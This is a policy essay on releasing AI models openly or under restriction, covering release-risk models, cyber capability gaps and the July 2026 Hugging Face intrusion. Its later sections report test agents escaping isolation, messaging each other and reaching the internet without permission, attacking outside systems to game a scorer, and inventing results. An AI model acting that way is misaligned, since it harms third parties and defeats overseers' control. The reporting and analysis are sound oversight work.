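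The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3, which was below the biological and cyber capability that OpenAI classes as "High". It may have slightly increased what people could do in biology with open-weight models, but it was not a substantial advance over them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original model.

This is good evidence about existing tools but much weaker evidence about the remaining steps in causing an outbreak, which require materials, equipment and laboratory skill. A model's score on test tasks can't show how much of that it replaces. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although its test was harder than most because it assumed that someone would misuse the model. The result may also become outdated, because copies of GPT-OSS will still be around when people have better ways of retraining them, and the worst case may then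 be more severe than it was in 2025.

The marginal-risk test can miss a gradual increase in risk, because each release counts as an existing tool when the next one is assessed. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and Kimi K3 reached step 17. A third model might reach step 23 without any single release looking like a large change. The choice of baseline can also determine the result in advance. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Taken literally, that would allow the company to publish a model as capable as the best hosted one, but without the hosted model's monitoring and safeguards.

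Dropping the comparison with substitutes would be worse, though, because a regulator could then ban a model that adds nothing to what attackers already have. Such a ban would hurt only the model's legitimate users.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. If the strongest closed models can find a new kind of flaw today, software companies need to repair it before an open-weight model can find it too. AISI's first public estimate of this lag for cyber capabilities, published in July 2026, was four to seven months. In internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

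AISI used 70 short tasks at four difficulty levels, from tasks suited to a technically trained novice to tasks that need an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also tested the models on attacks against simulated networks, including the 32-step attack later used for Kimi K3, with ten runs per model. It then looked for the closed model with the most similar results and compared the release dates.

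| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on short tasks | Lag | Result on the 32-step attack | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | As far as Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the simulated attack than a seven-month-old closed model that was never at the cyber frontier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the most out of them. The estimate covers only cyber capabilities, so a regulator can't use it to judge how far open models trail in biology.

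The comparison models were all released by February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen. If the four-to-seven-month lag held, an open-weight model would match them between August and November, but AISI says its results don't predict this. Kimi K3's scores show how large the gap in ability was in July.

There is a theoretical argument that gaps of this kind should shrink by themselves. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer whose spending on computing grows about 3.6-fold a year with one whose budget never grows. They use a standard formula for how a model's error in predicting text, *L*, falls with the computation *C* used to train it:

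*L*(*C*) = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

Because the exponent is small and negative, each further multiplication of computing power reduces the error by less. No amount of computing power brings the error below 1.7. Both developers benefit equally from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold a year), so the lead of the developer with the larger budget grows at first and later shrinks. With these numbers, the lead peaks a little over three years after the smaller budget was enough for a leading model, or after about ten years with an older estimate of the exponent.

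The argument is about cheap models, which are not always open. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that it holds for systems that learn from data they generate themselves, or in competitive settings (hacking is one), where a small difference in error may mean a large difference in results. Their data were also sparse. When they compared models by price, cheap ones were catching up with the best, but a comparison by number of parameters was inconclusive.

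### Leaving the dangerous ability out

Since users can undo refusal training, some developers try to keep a model from developing a dangerous ability at all. Moonshot says it did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026 and has since released for download. The company removed cyber-related data from the training material and practice environments but kept general coding skills. On its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%.

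By that count, the filtering doubled the share of problems the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The model still solved about four out of five and did better than Kimi K3. Nobody outside Moonshot AI has verified these figures. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, so it started with whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking, which may limit what the filtering could remove. Someone with enough data and computing power could also try to train the missing ability back in.

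That would take more work than removing a refusal, and the extra work may be enough to deter a casual misuser. AISI thinks no current method guarantees safety, but that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk. Toh and Jain propose testing whether a safeguard survives a deliberate attempt to train it away, which would be a sensible check on claims like Moonshot's.

The Chinese government, like developers in the country, worries about this. The Indian Express reported that the week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities.

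### Downloadable and usable are different

Anyone may download Kimi K3, but few people can run it. Even if each of its 2.8 trillion parameters took only half a byte, the file would fill about 1.4 terabytes, several times what a single AI chip can hold. Commey therefore treats a group as having access to such a model only once it has both the weights and the means to use them. A state agency might reach that point within days of a release, while a hospital's IT department might never reach it. Much smaller models run on far more modest equipment but are less capable.

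People who lack the hardware to run an open-weight model can rent access from companies other than the developer that host it, as AISI did in its own tests. At the developers' advertised prices, one full-length attempt at the simulated network attack would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the Claude models. A host can monitor and ban customers, which restores part of the control the developer gave up, but a banned customer can try another host, including one that doesn't monitor anyone.

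A licence doesn't restore much control either. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence permits use, modification and distribution, but requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, and larger products to display the model's name. Those terms protect Moonshot's business and brand but would not deter a criminal.

### The case for open release

Supporters of open release claim at least five benefits, and the evidence for them is uneven.

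Lower cost is the best-measured benefit of openly released models. AISI compared prices on cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use advertised prices, and the savings may differ for other kinds of work. Lower prices also help attackers. Still, the savings are a large advantage for a small company or a university that needs a good model rather than the best one.

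An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep its documents private, because it doesn't have to send them to the model's developer. A hospital or a law firm may consider that essential. The benefit depends on having the hardware, because an organisation that uses the model through a hosting company sends its data to that company.

Open weights allow independent scrutiny, though it is hard to say how much this has improved safety. Some research requires access to the weights, including part of the work of AISI's Model Transparency team, and researchers who have them don't need a company's permission. But outsiders can also learn a good deal about a hosted model. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 first appeared on 23 July 2026, before the date by which Moonshot had promised to release the weights. The testers worked without them, but the way Moonshot hosted the model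 restricted which tests they could run.

Open-weight models make users less dependent on a single supplier, because a provider can't alter or discontinue a copy that someone else runs. The June 2026 order that forced two Anthropic models off the market showed that customers can lose a hosted model suddenly for political reasons. An organisation with its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept using it. It would still depend on the developer for new versions and on whoever sells it chips or computing time.

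The claim that open models increase competition rests mostly on reasoning. A company that can build a product on free weights doesn't have to train a model or accept a large provider's terms, so providers should have to lower their prices or improve their service. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot charges a third less for the new model than for Kimi K3, which fits the argument. A hosted provider cutting its prices because of an open rival would be better evidence. The new model's licence also limits some competition, because a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs Moonshot's agreement to sell the model as a service.

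Supporters also argue that open weights help defenders. Moonshot says they let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. The argument is plausible, though not itself evidence, because a flaw has to be found before anyone can repair or exploit it. If it is right, restricting open weights could take tools away from the people the restriction is meant to protect.

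## Whom withholding a model delays

Restricting access to a model keeps it from many defenders, although supporters often say that it gives defenders time to prepare while attackers wait for a dangerous capability. It improves safety only if it delays attackers more than defenders, or if it stops people who have no other way to get the capability. A state agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal the model file, distil a hosted version, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model. A hospital's security team could realistically use only the foreign model.

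### The race for a substitute

Commey calculates how long a developer delays defenders and sophisticated adversaries by keeping a model under its control. Both groups look for an adequate substitute, meaning another way to do the particular job. Adversaries find one at a rate of λS per year and defenders at a rate of λD. If the rates are constant, the average wait is one divided by the rate. Commey's illustrative values are λS = 0.95 and λD = 0.70, so adversaries wait 1.05 years on average and defenders wait 1.43.

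Early access matters more than late access, so the calculation also needs a discount rate, ρ. Commey sets it at 0.35 per year, which makes access a year from now worth about 70% as much as access today. Someone who finds a substitute at time *T* and keeps it has total discounted access of e^(−ρ*T*)/ρ. Since *T* is uncertain, Commey averages over all possible waits. The average of e^(−ρ*T*) is λ/(λ + ρ), which gives the expected discounted access, *A*:

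*A* = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

For adversaries this is 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09 discounted years. For defenders it is 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90. The gap is about 0.18 discounted years in the adversaries' favour.

Anyone who had the model from the start would get 1/ρ, or 2.86 discounted years. The restriction therefore delays both groups, but defenders lose more, 0.95 discounted years compared with 0.77 for adversaries. With this formula, adversaries lose less than defenders whenever λS is greater than λD, whatever the discount rate.

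Withholding a model can also delay adversaries more than defenders. If defenders find substitutes quickly (λD = 1.5) and adversaries slowly (λS = 0.2), most defenders will have one within a year anyway. Releasing the model would then add about 3.7 times as much expected capability to adversaries as to defenders at the end of that year, assuming it is equally useful to both.

The size of the gap depends on routes that attackers have and defenders lack, such as theft. A rival's open release is available to both. If such releases came every six months on average, adding 2 to each rate, the gap would fall from 0.18 discounted years to about 0.02. Withholding a model would then delay neither group for long, which would weaken both the claim that restriction favours attackers and the claim that it protects defenders.

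### People who have no other route

Restriction may still be the better policy even where it favours sophisticated adversaries, because it also keeps models from opportunists, who would misuse a model if it were easy to get but won't steal one or train their own. They almost never find a substitute, so a public release gives them nearly the whole capability at once.

In Commey's baseline, opportunistic misuse lowers social welfare by 0.62 units a year if the developer publishes the weights with minimal restrictions. Publishing them with safeguards reduces the loss to about 0.24, because the safeguards deter 62% of the misuse. Controlled access reduces it to about 0.02. If there are many opportunists and each does serious harm, preventing that misuse can easily be worth more than what defenders lose by waiting.

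If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding another one takes nothing from that state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. The case for withholding then has to depend on the opportunists it stops and the permanent losses it avoids.

To account for permanent losses, the baseline includes a one-time penalty of 0.38 units for a release with safeguards, 0.52 for one with minimal restrictions, and zero for controlled access. If a system could contribute to a large enough catastrophe, this penalty would outweigh every other term, and no benefit to defenders could justify release. Commey's model can't be used to determine whether a given system is that dangerous, because the analyst has to supply the estimate of a catastrophe's harm.

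Barnett (2026), who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for restriction in *The Closing Window* because he considers the release of "catastrophically dangerous" models almost impossible to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so a government that tried to contain a released model would have to monitor very small computing clusters. Governments may also fail to notice when they pass the point of no return, so he wants them to act early.

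The argument is strong for a model that really belongs in this category. But Barnett defines the category broadly enough to include systems that someone could modify to help build a dangerous successor. Under that definition, quite speculative harms could justify withholding a model, even though withholding it hurts defenders immediately.

### A head start for selected defenders

A defender-first window is a period in which selected defenders have a model before its general release. It gives them a real head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ per year and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is:

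μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries in a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that somebody finishes before the window closes.

Commey gives an example in which a year-long window is nearly useless. With μ = 0.5, defenders take two years on average to deploy protection, and with λS = 4, adversaries take three months to find a substitute. The window works about 11% of the time, and extending it forever would barely raise that chance, because adversaries usually find a substitute before defenders deploy protection. With Commey's baseline values (μ = 2.5 and λS = 0.95), the same one-year window works about 70% of the time, and a three-month window works about 42% of the time. The length of a window is therefore a poor guide to its value unless one also knows how fast the two sides move.

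A competing model, from *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), is much more favourable to such windows. It treats security as a race over individual software flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. Because the defender's route is longer, giving both sides a better AI model at the same time mostly speeds up the attacks. In the simulation, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 as their shared AI model improved from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, while defenders were hardly better off.

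Giving the new model to defenders first produced the best result in 80% to 95% of the simulated cases, depending on the pair of models. For Mythos Preview, the best window was about 24 weeks with two flaws to fix and about 12 weeks with one. These figures rest on weak inputs, because Landolt and colleagues got the models' capabilities from a panel of five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1. Landolt and colleagues also assume that attackers are stuck with the previous generation of models until the window closes, which rules out Commey's concern that attackers might find a substitute in the meantime.

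Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, provides some evidence about the effects of early access. It gave a group of large US technology firms access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. Anthropic said it would not make the model generally available, so the head start had no scheduled end. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 participating firms with Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from its models. Participants more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to the Chinese firms and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

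The share of the participants' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws did not change, and the share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers weren't using. Each disclosure also tells attackers about a weakness, so it is a good result that the extra disclosures did not lead to more exploitation. Some of those extra flaws might have been exploited later if nobody had fixed them. But Mosk could not observe whether users installed the patches, or measure how secure their systems became.

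The programme also left many defenders out. Independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws to software companies, had no access to Mythos Preview. Those who had previously worked only on the participants' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. They stayed in the field, so the exclusion may have usefully moved their effort to code the model had not searched. But it didn't help excluded firms that wanted to search their own code with the best available tool.

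### Which policy comes out best

Commey compares four policies by varying 13 inputs across 2,048 combinations and recording which policy produces the highest welfare in each.

| Policy | Who gets the model | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Everyone at once, with removable safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | Selected defenders, then everyone | 31.3% |
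| Controlled access | Users whom the provider admits | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Everyone at once, with few safeguards | 6.8% |

These shares depend heavily on the range of values that Commey allows for each input, so they are not probabilities that each policy is right. With narrower ranges, controlled access wins 7.7% of the time. With wider ones, it wins 32.3% of the time and almost ties with safeguarded open weights, at 33.4%. The share for minimally restricted weights rises from 0.5% to 10.6%. An analyst could therefore make controlled access look like a fringe option or a leading one by changing only the ranges. Some of the wins are also very narrow, especially for the defender-first window, which has a negligible margin in 118 of its 642 wins.

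Controlled access wins 25.3% of the combinations in which adversaries are slowest to find substitutes and 12.9% of those in which they are fastest. The amount of opportunistic misuse matters much more. Controlled access wins 2.5% of combinations when such misuse is lowest and 38.2% when it is highest. The wider benefits of access, such as privacy and competition, also matter a great deal. How quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes may therefore not be the main consideration, though it features often in arguments about withholding.

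Defenders may also need time to get a released model working. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for Kimi K3. When Commey adds such delays to the baseline case, immediate release with safeguards beats a defender-first window only if defenders get the model working sooner than sophisticated adversaries do.

Commey chose the rates, harms and benefits in the model to illustrate how the arguments work and estimated none of them from data, so two people can use the model to find out what they disagree about, but not who is right. AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, but this doesn't give a value for λS, because it is a gap between release dates rather than the time a particular group needs to obtain a model and put it to use. Nobody has measured how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, or how many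 attackers act only because a public release makes it easy.

### What GPT-2 and Hugging Face can show

GPT-2 is the best-known case of a developer withholding a language model. OpenAI announced it in 2019, released it in stages and published the largest version's weights 264 days after the announcement. Developers have since released many models much faster. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 on the day it announced the model, as did DeepSeek with R1 and OpenAI with GPT-OSS. Kimi K3's weights followed 11 days after its announcement.

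GPT-2 shows that a developer can hold a model back and then release it as intended, which is an assumption of Commey's model, but not that the delay made anyone safer. There was no immediate release of GPT-2 for comparison, and the release dates don't show how soon adversaries could have found a substitute or what defenders built in the meantime. If little harm followed, the staged release may have prevented more, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous.

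In July 2026 the safeguards on leading AI models hindered a defender. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating an intrusion that OpenAI's models had carried out during a test. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the attacker had done. They first sent the material to leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and malicious code.

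The staff then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own machines. It finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running it locally also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys it referred to, inside the company.

Opponents of restriction quickly cited the case. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform easily. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that open models are the fastest way to equip all defenders rather than only the biggest companies. His company's business depends on open models, but that doesn't make his account of what happened to its security team false.

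Sacks is right that safeguards got in the way of a legitimate defender. But in his conclusion he ignores the opportunists the same safeguards may stop. Hugging Face was more careful in its disclosure, saying that the experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack.

The case can't show how often hosted models block work of this kind, since it is a single incident and Hugging Face did not name the providers. It also doesn't establish that GLM-5.2 was the only model that could have done the job, because nobody ran the same analysis on several models under the same conditions. The case is a poor example of an attacker getting around a restriction, too. OpenAI (2026) explained five days after the disclosure that the intruders were its own models, one of them unreleased, and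 that it had deliberately reduced their refusals for the test. Ordinary hosted access did not cause the intrusion, and it is not clear that wider public access to model weights would have prevented it.

### Windows, emergency access and tiers

If the value of a defender-first window depends entirely on what defenders do with it, it makes sense to tie its length to their progress instead of a date. Commey suggests milestones such as tested patches, protected systems and coverage of widely used open-source components, with support for organisations that could not otherwise finish the work. These milestones would show if the selected firms were fixing very little despite their privileged access.

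Patches shipped are an imperfect measure, however, partly because users still have to install them. Landolt and colleagues use an industry average of about 63 days for repairing flaws in the software sector. A published patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. If the window stays open until every milestone is met, one slow software company could delay access for everyone else, and a developer that profits from exclusive access would have little reason to complain. A maximum length would prevent an open-ended delay, but the window might then close before the patches are ready.

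Hugging Face's staff needed help within hours, which calls for a different remedy. Commey proposes that providers offer an emergency mode to responders they have already identified. Each authorisation would cover a single case, responders would work in an isolated environment, and the provider would keep tamper-evident logs to review afterwards. Another possibility is to give critical organisations a vetted model to run on their own machines, without necessarily publishing it.

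SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* names two existing programmes for vetted users, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Project Glasswing. But OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the intrusion, when Hugging Face had already begun investigating with open models. Vetting is of little use in an emergency unless it happens beforehand, and smaller organisations may not think to apply until they are under attack.

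Emergency access would also attract attackers. The intruders at Hugging Face stole credentials, and an attacker who stole an approved responder's credentials might be able to switch off a model's safeguards. A victim using a hosted model's emergency mode would still have to send sensitive material to the provider, while a self-hosted model needs staff who know how to use it. Like Hugging Face, the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* nevertheless advises security teams to plan for refusals when they choose their forensic tools.

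Toh and Jain propose a more general system with three tiers of access. Models for learning would have limited capabilities and be open to anyone, even anonymously. Models for research and development would require registration, identity checks and monitoring that become stricter as capability rises. Frontier models would be available only to vetted organisations for approved purposes, with full records of use and no public weights. Regulators or an independent body, rather than the developers, would run the system. They would judge each model on its capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record, and the most worrying of these would decide its tier.

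Tiers would keep low-risk models widely available while letting providers cut off dangerous users, though Toh and Jain acknowledge that tiers would not eliminate misuse. The system could also reproduce the inequality that Commey describes, since a large bank can pass vetting more easily than a volunteer who maintains widely used software. It might also treat open-weight models harshly, because a model with removable safeguards would get the narrowest access its tier allows or move up a tier. A foreign developer outside the system could still publish a comparable model for anyone to download, including the attackers whom the top tier was meant to exclude.

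## Why unsupervised developers cause alarm, and two opposite remedies

Rules about who may use a model can't prevent accidents that happen before it has any users. Barnett argues that the danger can begin once a developer has trained a model, because even a developer that deleted every copy probably couldn't prove it to a rival government. People also fear that an unsupervised developer will decide privately who may use a powerful model and will accumulate economic and political power. Some of them want to bind developers by law, while others want to disperse their power through open models, competition and public computing.

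### Accidents inside the company

A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible for the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) began getting around their isolation during training in May. They left messages for one another and reached the internet, though OpenAI had allowed neither. In July, OpenAI tested agents on difficult hacking tasks, some of which may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck started looking for help in other companies' systems.

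An outside review, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. They were wrong about how the scoring worked, so the attack did not improve their results.

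OpenAI had several chances to stop this. One of its teams noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the affected system, but the people leading the repair did not know what the messages meant, so the tests resumed.

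Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI then took about a week to learn of the break-in. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, it found evidence that its own agents were responsible. By then Hugging Face had gone to the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

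OpenAI already had software that reads an agent's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI now estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring using the behaviour it found in this incident, so the software may still miss a different kind of incident.

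The agents were also running without the protections OpenAI gives its customers. In a test it built afterwards, OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding its public product could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. A law that covers only released products would therefore cover the safer version but not the one that caused the accident. Some of the cause lay earlier, in training, where OpenAI found it had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating.

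In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-deployment tests, Axios reported. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations. In May, before any of these disclosures, METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping a test environment or inventing results. The count doesn't show how common such behaviour is, because it doesn't include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, but it makes it unlikely that the problem is limited to OpenAI.

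The damage in July was limited. The agents took some private data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face, and nobody has reported physical harm. Developers have a good reason to test models with their safeguards lowered, since a model that refuses every hacking task reveals little about what it could do for someone who removed the refusals. Banning such tests would leave everyone knowing less about the models, so it makes more sense to demand that developers properly contain and watch the models during testing.

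### Private decisions about use

A developer that hosts its own model also decides what customers may do with it. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk". Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen such limits. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

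People who fear state power may be glad that a company could refuse a government's request. But this protection depends on the company's managers and ends once a competitor agrees. People who fear private power may ask why those managers should set limits on an elected government. A law on military uses of AI would address both concerns better than a contract, because it would bind every supplier and voters could change it.

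Private refusals can also hurt people whom nobody meant to exclude. Hugging Face investigators, for example, turned to a Chinese open-weight model when hosted models blocked their work. The US government has protected itself against some of these refusals. A June 2026 memorandum, which Commey describes, requires agencies to prevent vendors from disabling or materially changing systems used for national security. The memorandum covers AI used inside government, so it does not protect a hospital whose provider cuts off its access.

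### Concentrated power

The economic worry is that training and running large models takes so much computing power, data and money that it favours companies that already have all three. Smith and colleagues add that some of these companies invest in data centres and chips, which gives them advantages that are hard for others to copy.

Power over AI goes beyond market share. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, distinguish economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. They argue that some advanced AI systems now exercise such power themselves. They propose treating these systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, with checks and balances among all four. They don't claim that the systems are conscious or deserve rights. They object that existing law covers separate injuries to individuals but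 not a gradual change in who shapes public knowledge or makes important decisions.

That complaint is persuasive, but adding a fourth actor may obscure who is responsible. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated in ways that no human directed, but OpenAI chose their tasks, left its monitors off and let the tests continue. To prevent a repeat, a regulator would have to give orders to the company, however it classified the agents.

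Barnett lists the political influence of AI companies among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, because it could deepen society's dependence on the technology and make states less willing to accept international inspection. He considers this influence reversible, unlike the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Anyone who agrees should be more willing to tolerate a powerful company than a dangerous release. Someone who thinks an entrenched company could block every later attempt to control it has reason to rank the two the other way.

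### What companies gain from restriction and openness

Companies' commercial interests make it harder to judge their advice about safety. Commey represents a developer's own objective with a short formula:

*U* = π − χ*J*

Here π is the profit from a release policy, *J* is the total expected harm, discounted over time, and χ is the share of that harm the developer must bear.

Suppose a company that sells computing services would earn 10 by publishing a model and 4 by hosting it. Publishing would cause harm of 20 and hosting harm of 5. If the company bears a tenth of the harm, publishing is worth 8 to it and hosting 3.5, so it publishes. If it bears all the harm, publishing is worth −10 and hosting −1, so it hosts. It switches to hosting once its share of the harm exceeds 40%.

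If the profits were swapped, so that hosting earned 10 and publishing earned 4, the company would host the model even if publishing it did no harm. Its choice is therefore very weak evidence about whether publishing is dangerous.

Hosting a model gives the provider subscription revenue, data about how people use the model, and customers who find it hard to leave, whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. Openness can be just as profitable for a different business. A company may publish a model to make a competitor's product cheap, to set a technical standard or to attract developers to its other services, while strangers are harmed by misuse. Chip makers gain too, and a cloud provider can profit either way, because both hosted and downloaded models need computers. Meta, which published Llama 3.1, acknowledges that it also benefits from wide adoption of its models.

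Openness can strengthen a dominant company. Smith and colleagues note that in the history of open-source software, large firms sometimes entrenched their position while profiting from volunteers' work. But restricting access can protect the public as well as a company's revenue. Commey suggests separately assessing the security benefits, the benefits of access, the company's profits and the harm to others, which would at least keep people from judging a restriction by the company's motives instead of by evidence.

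### Binding the developer

Supporters of binding rules propose several tools. An outside auditor checks whether a company does what it has promised or what the law requires. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to its systems and staff. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A law could require one before the company proceeds. Liability makes the company pay for harm after it happens.

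METR's work at OpenAI came close to embedded evaluation and is a rare example of what outsiders can learn when a developer voluntarily gives them access. METR had recommended more access than it got.

| | What METR recommends after a serious incident | What its investigators did at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Time** | Possibly weeks or months | Six days on the premises |
| **Causes in training** | Search the training data and trace the behaviour to its source | Earlier incidents in training were out of scope |
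| **The company's remedies** | Judge whether they would address the causes | Out of scope |
| **Records** | Complete transcripts or environments for the relevant incidents | About 1,300 transcripts and a large but incomplete set of messages |

OpenAI set the dates that the review could cover and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no fee, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI also went beyond the two-day visit it had planned, twice inviting the investigators back and giving them more data when they pointed out gaps.

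A less obvious weakness is that METR had to consider whether developers would invite it back. METR says it worried that its investigation might discourage developers from calling in outsiders, and that this affected some decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its findings. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticised OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent review. The commenter wanted companies to grant the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates transport accidents in the United States, and wanted investigations of severe incidents to be compulsory if companies refuse. A legal right of entry would free inspectors from depending on a company's goodwill, but it might also make companies less forthcoming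 about anything the law didn't require them to share.

Existing law lets prosecutors obtain records that a company would rather keep private, but usually only after something has gone wrong. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

Safety cases are meant to work earlier. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues object that safety cases assume somebody can specify the risks in advance. The July accident supports their objection, since OpenAI had tested the environment meant to contain its agents, and they escaped through flaws nobody knew about. A safety case written in June would probably have cited those tests as evidence of safety. It might still have helped if it had required OpenAI to show that monitors were running and to name who could stop a test. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule. After the most severe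 alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. No law requires this rule, so OpenAI can relax it whenever it likes.

Liability raises χ, the share of harm that a developer bears. It suits an accident like July's, where investigators could identify both the attacker and the victim. It is much weaker against a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. It also does little about excessive restriction, because a hospital could hardly sue a developer for not publishing a model that might have helped it prevent an attack.

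Audits and safety cases also do not reduce a company's market power. A developer that passes every inspection keeps its customers, data and computing power, and may find its products easier to sell.

### The employees' request for a way to slow down

Competition can undermine a company's intention to be careful. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI may soon automate much of AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace this development.

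The statement's signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the reasoning is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies want common rules and a way to verify that everyone follows them. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026).

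Those who signed are a small part of the workforce. The blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an early count, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The percentages don't measure how many others agreed, and senior researchers were more likely to sign. Still, the statement should not be presented as the view of most employees at these companies.

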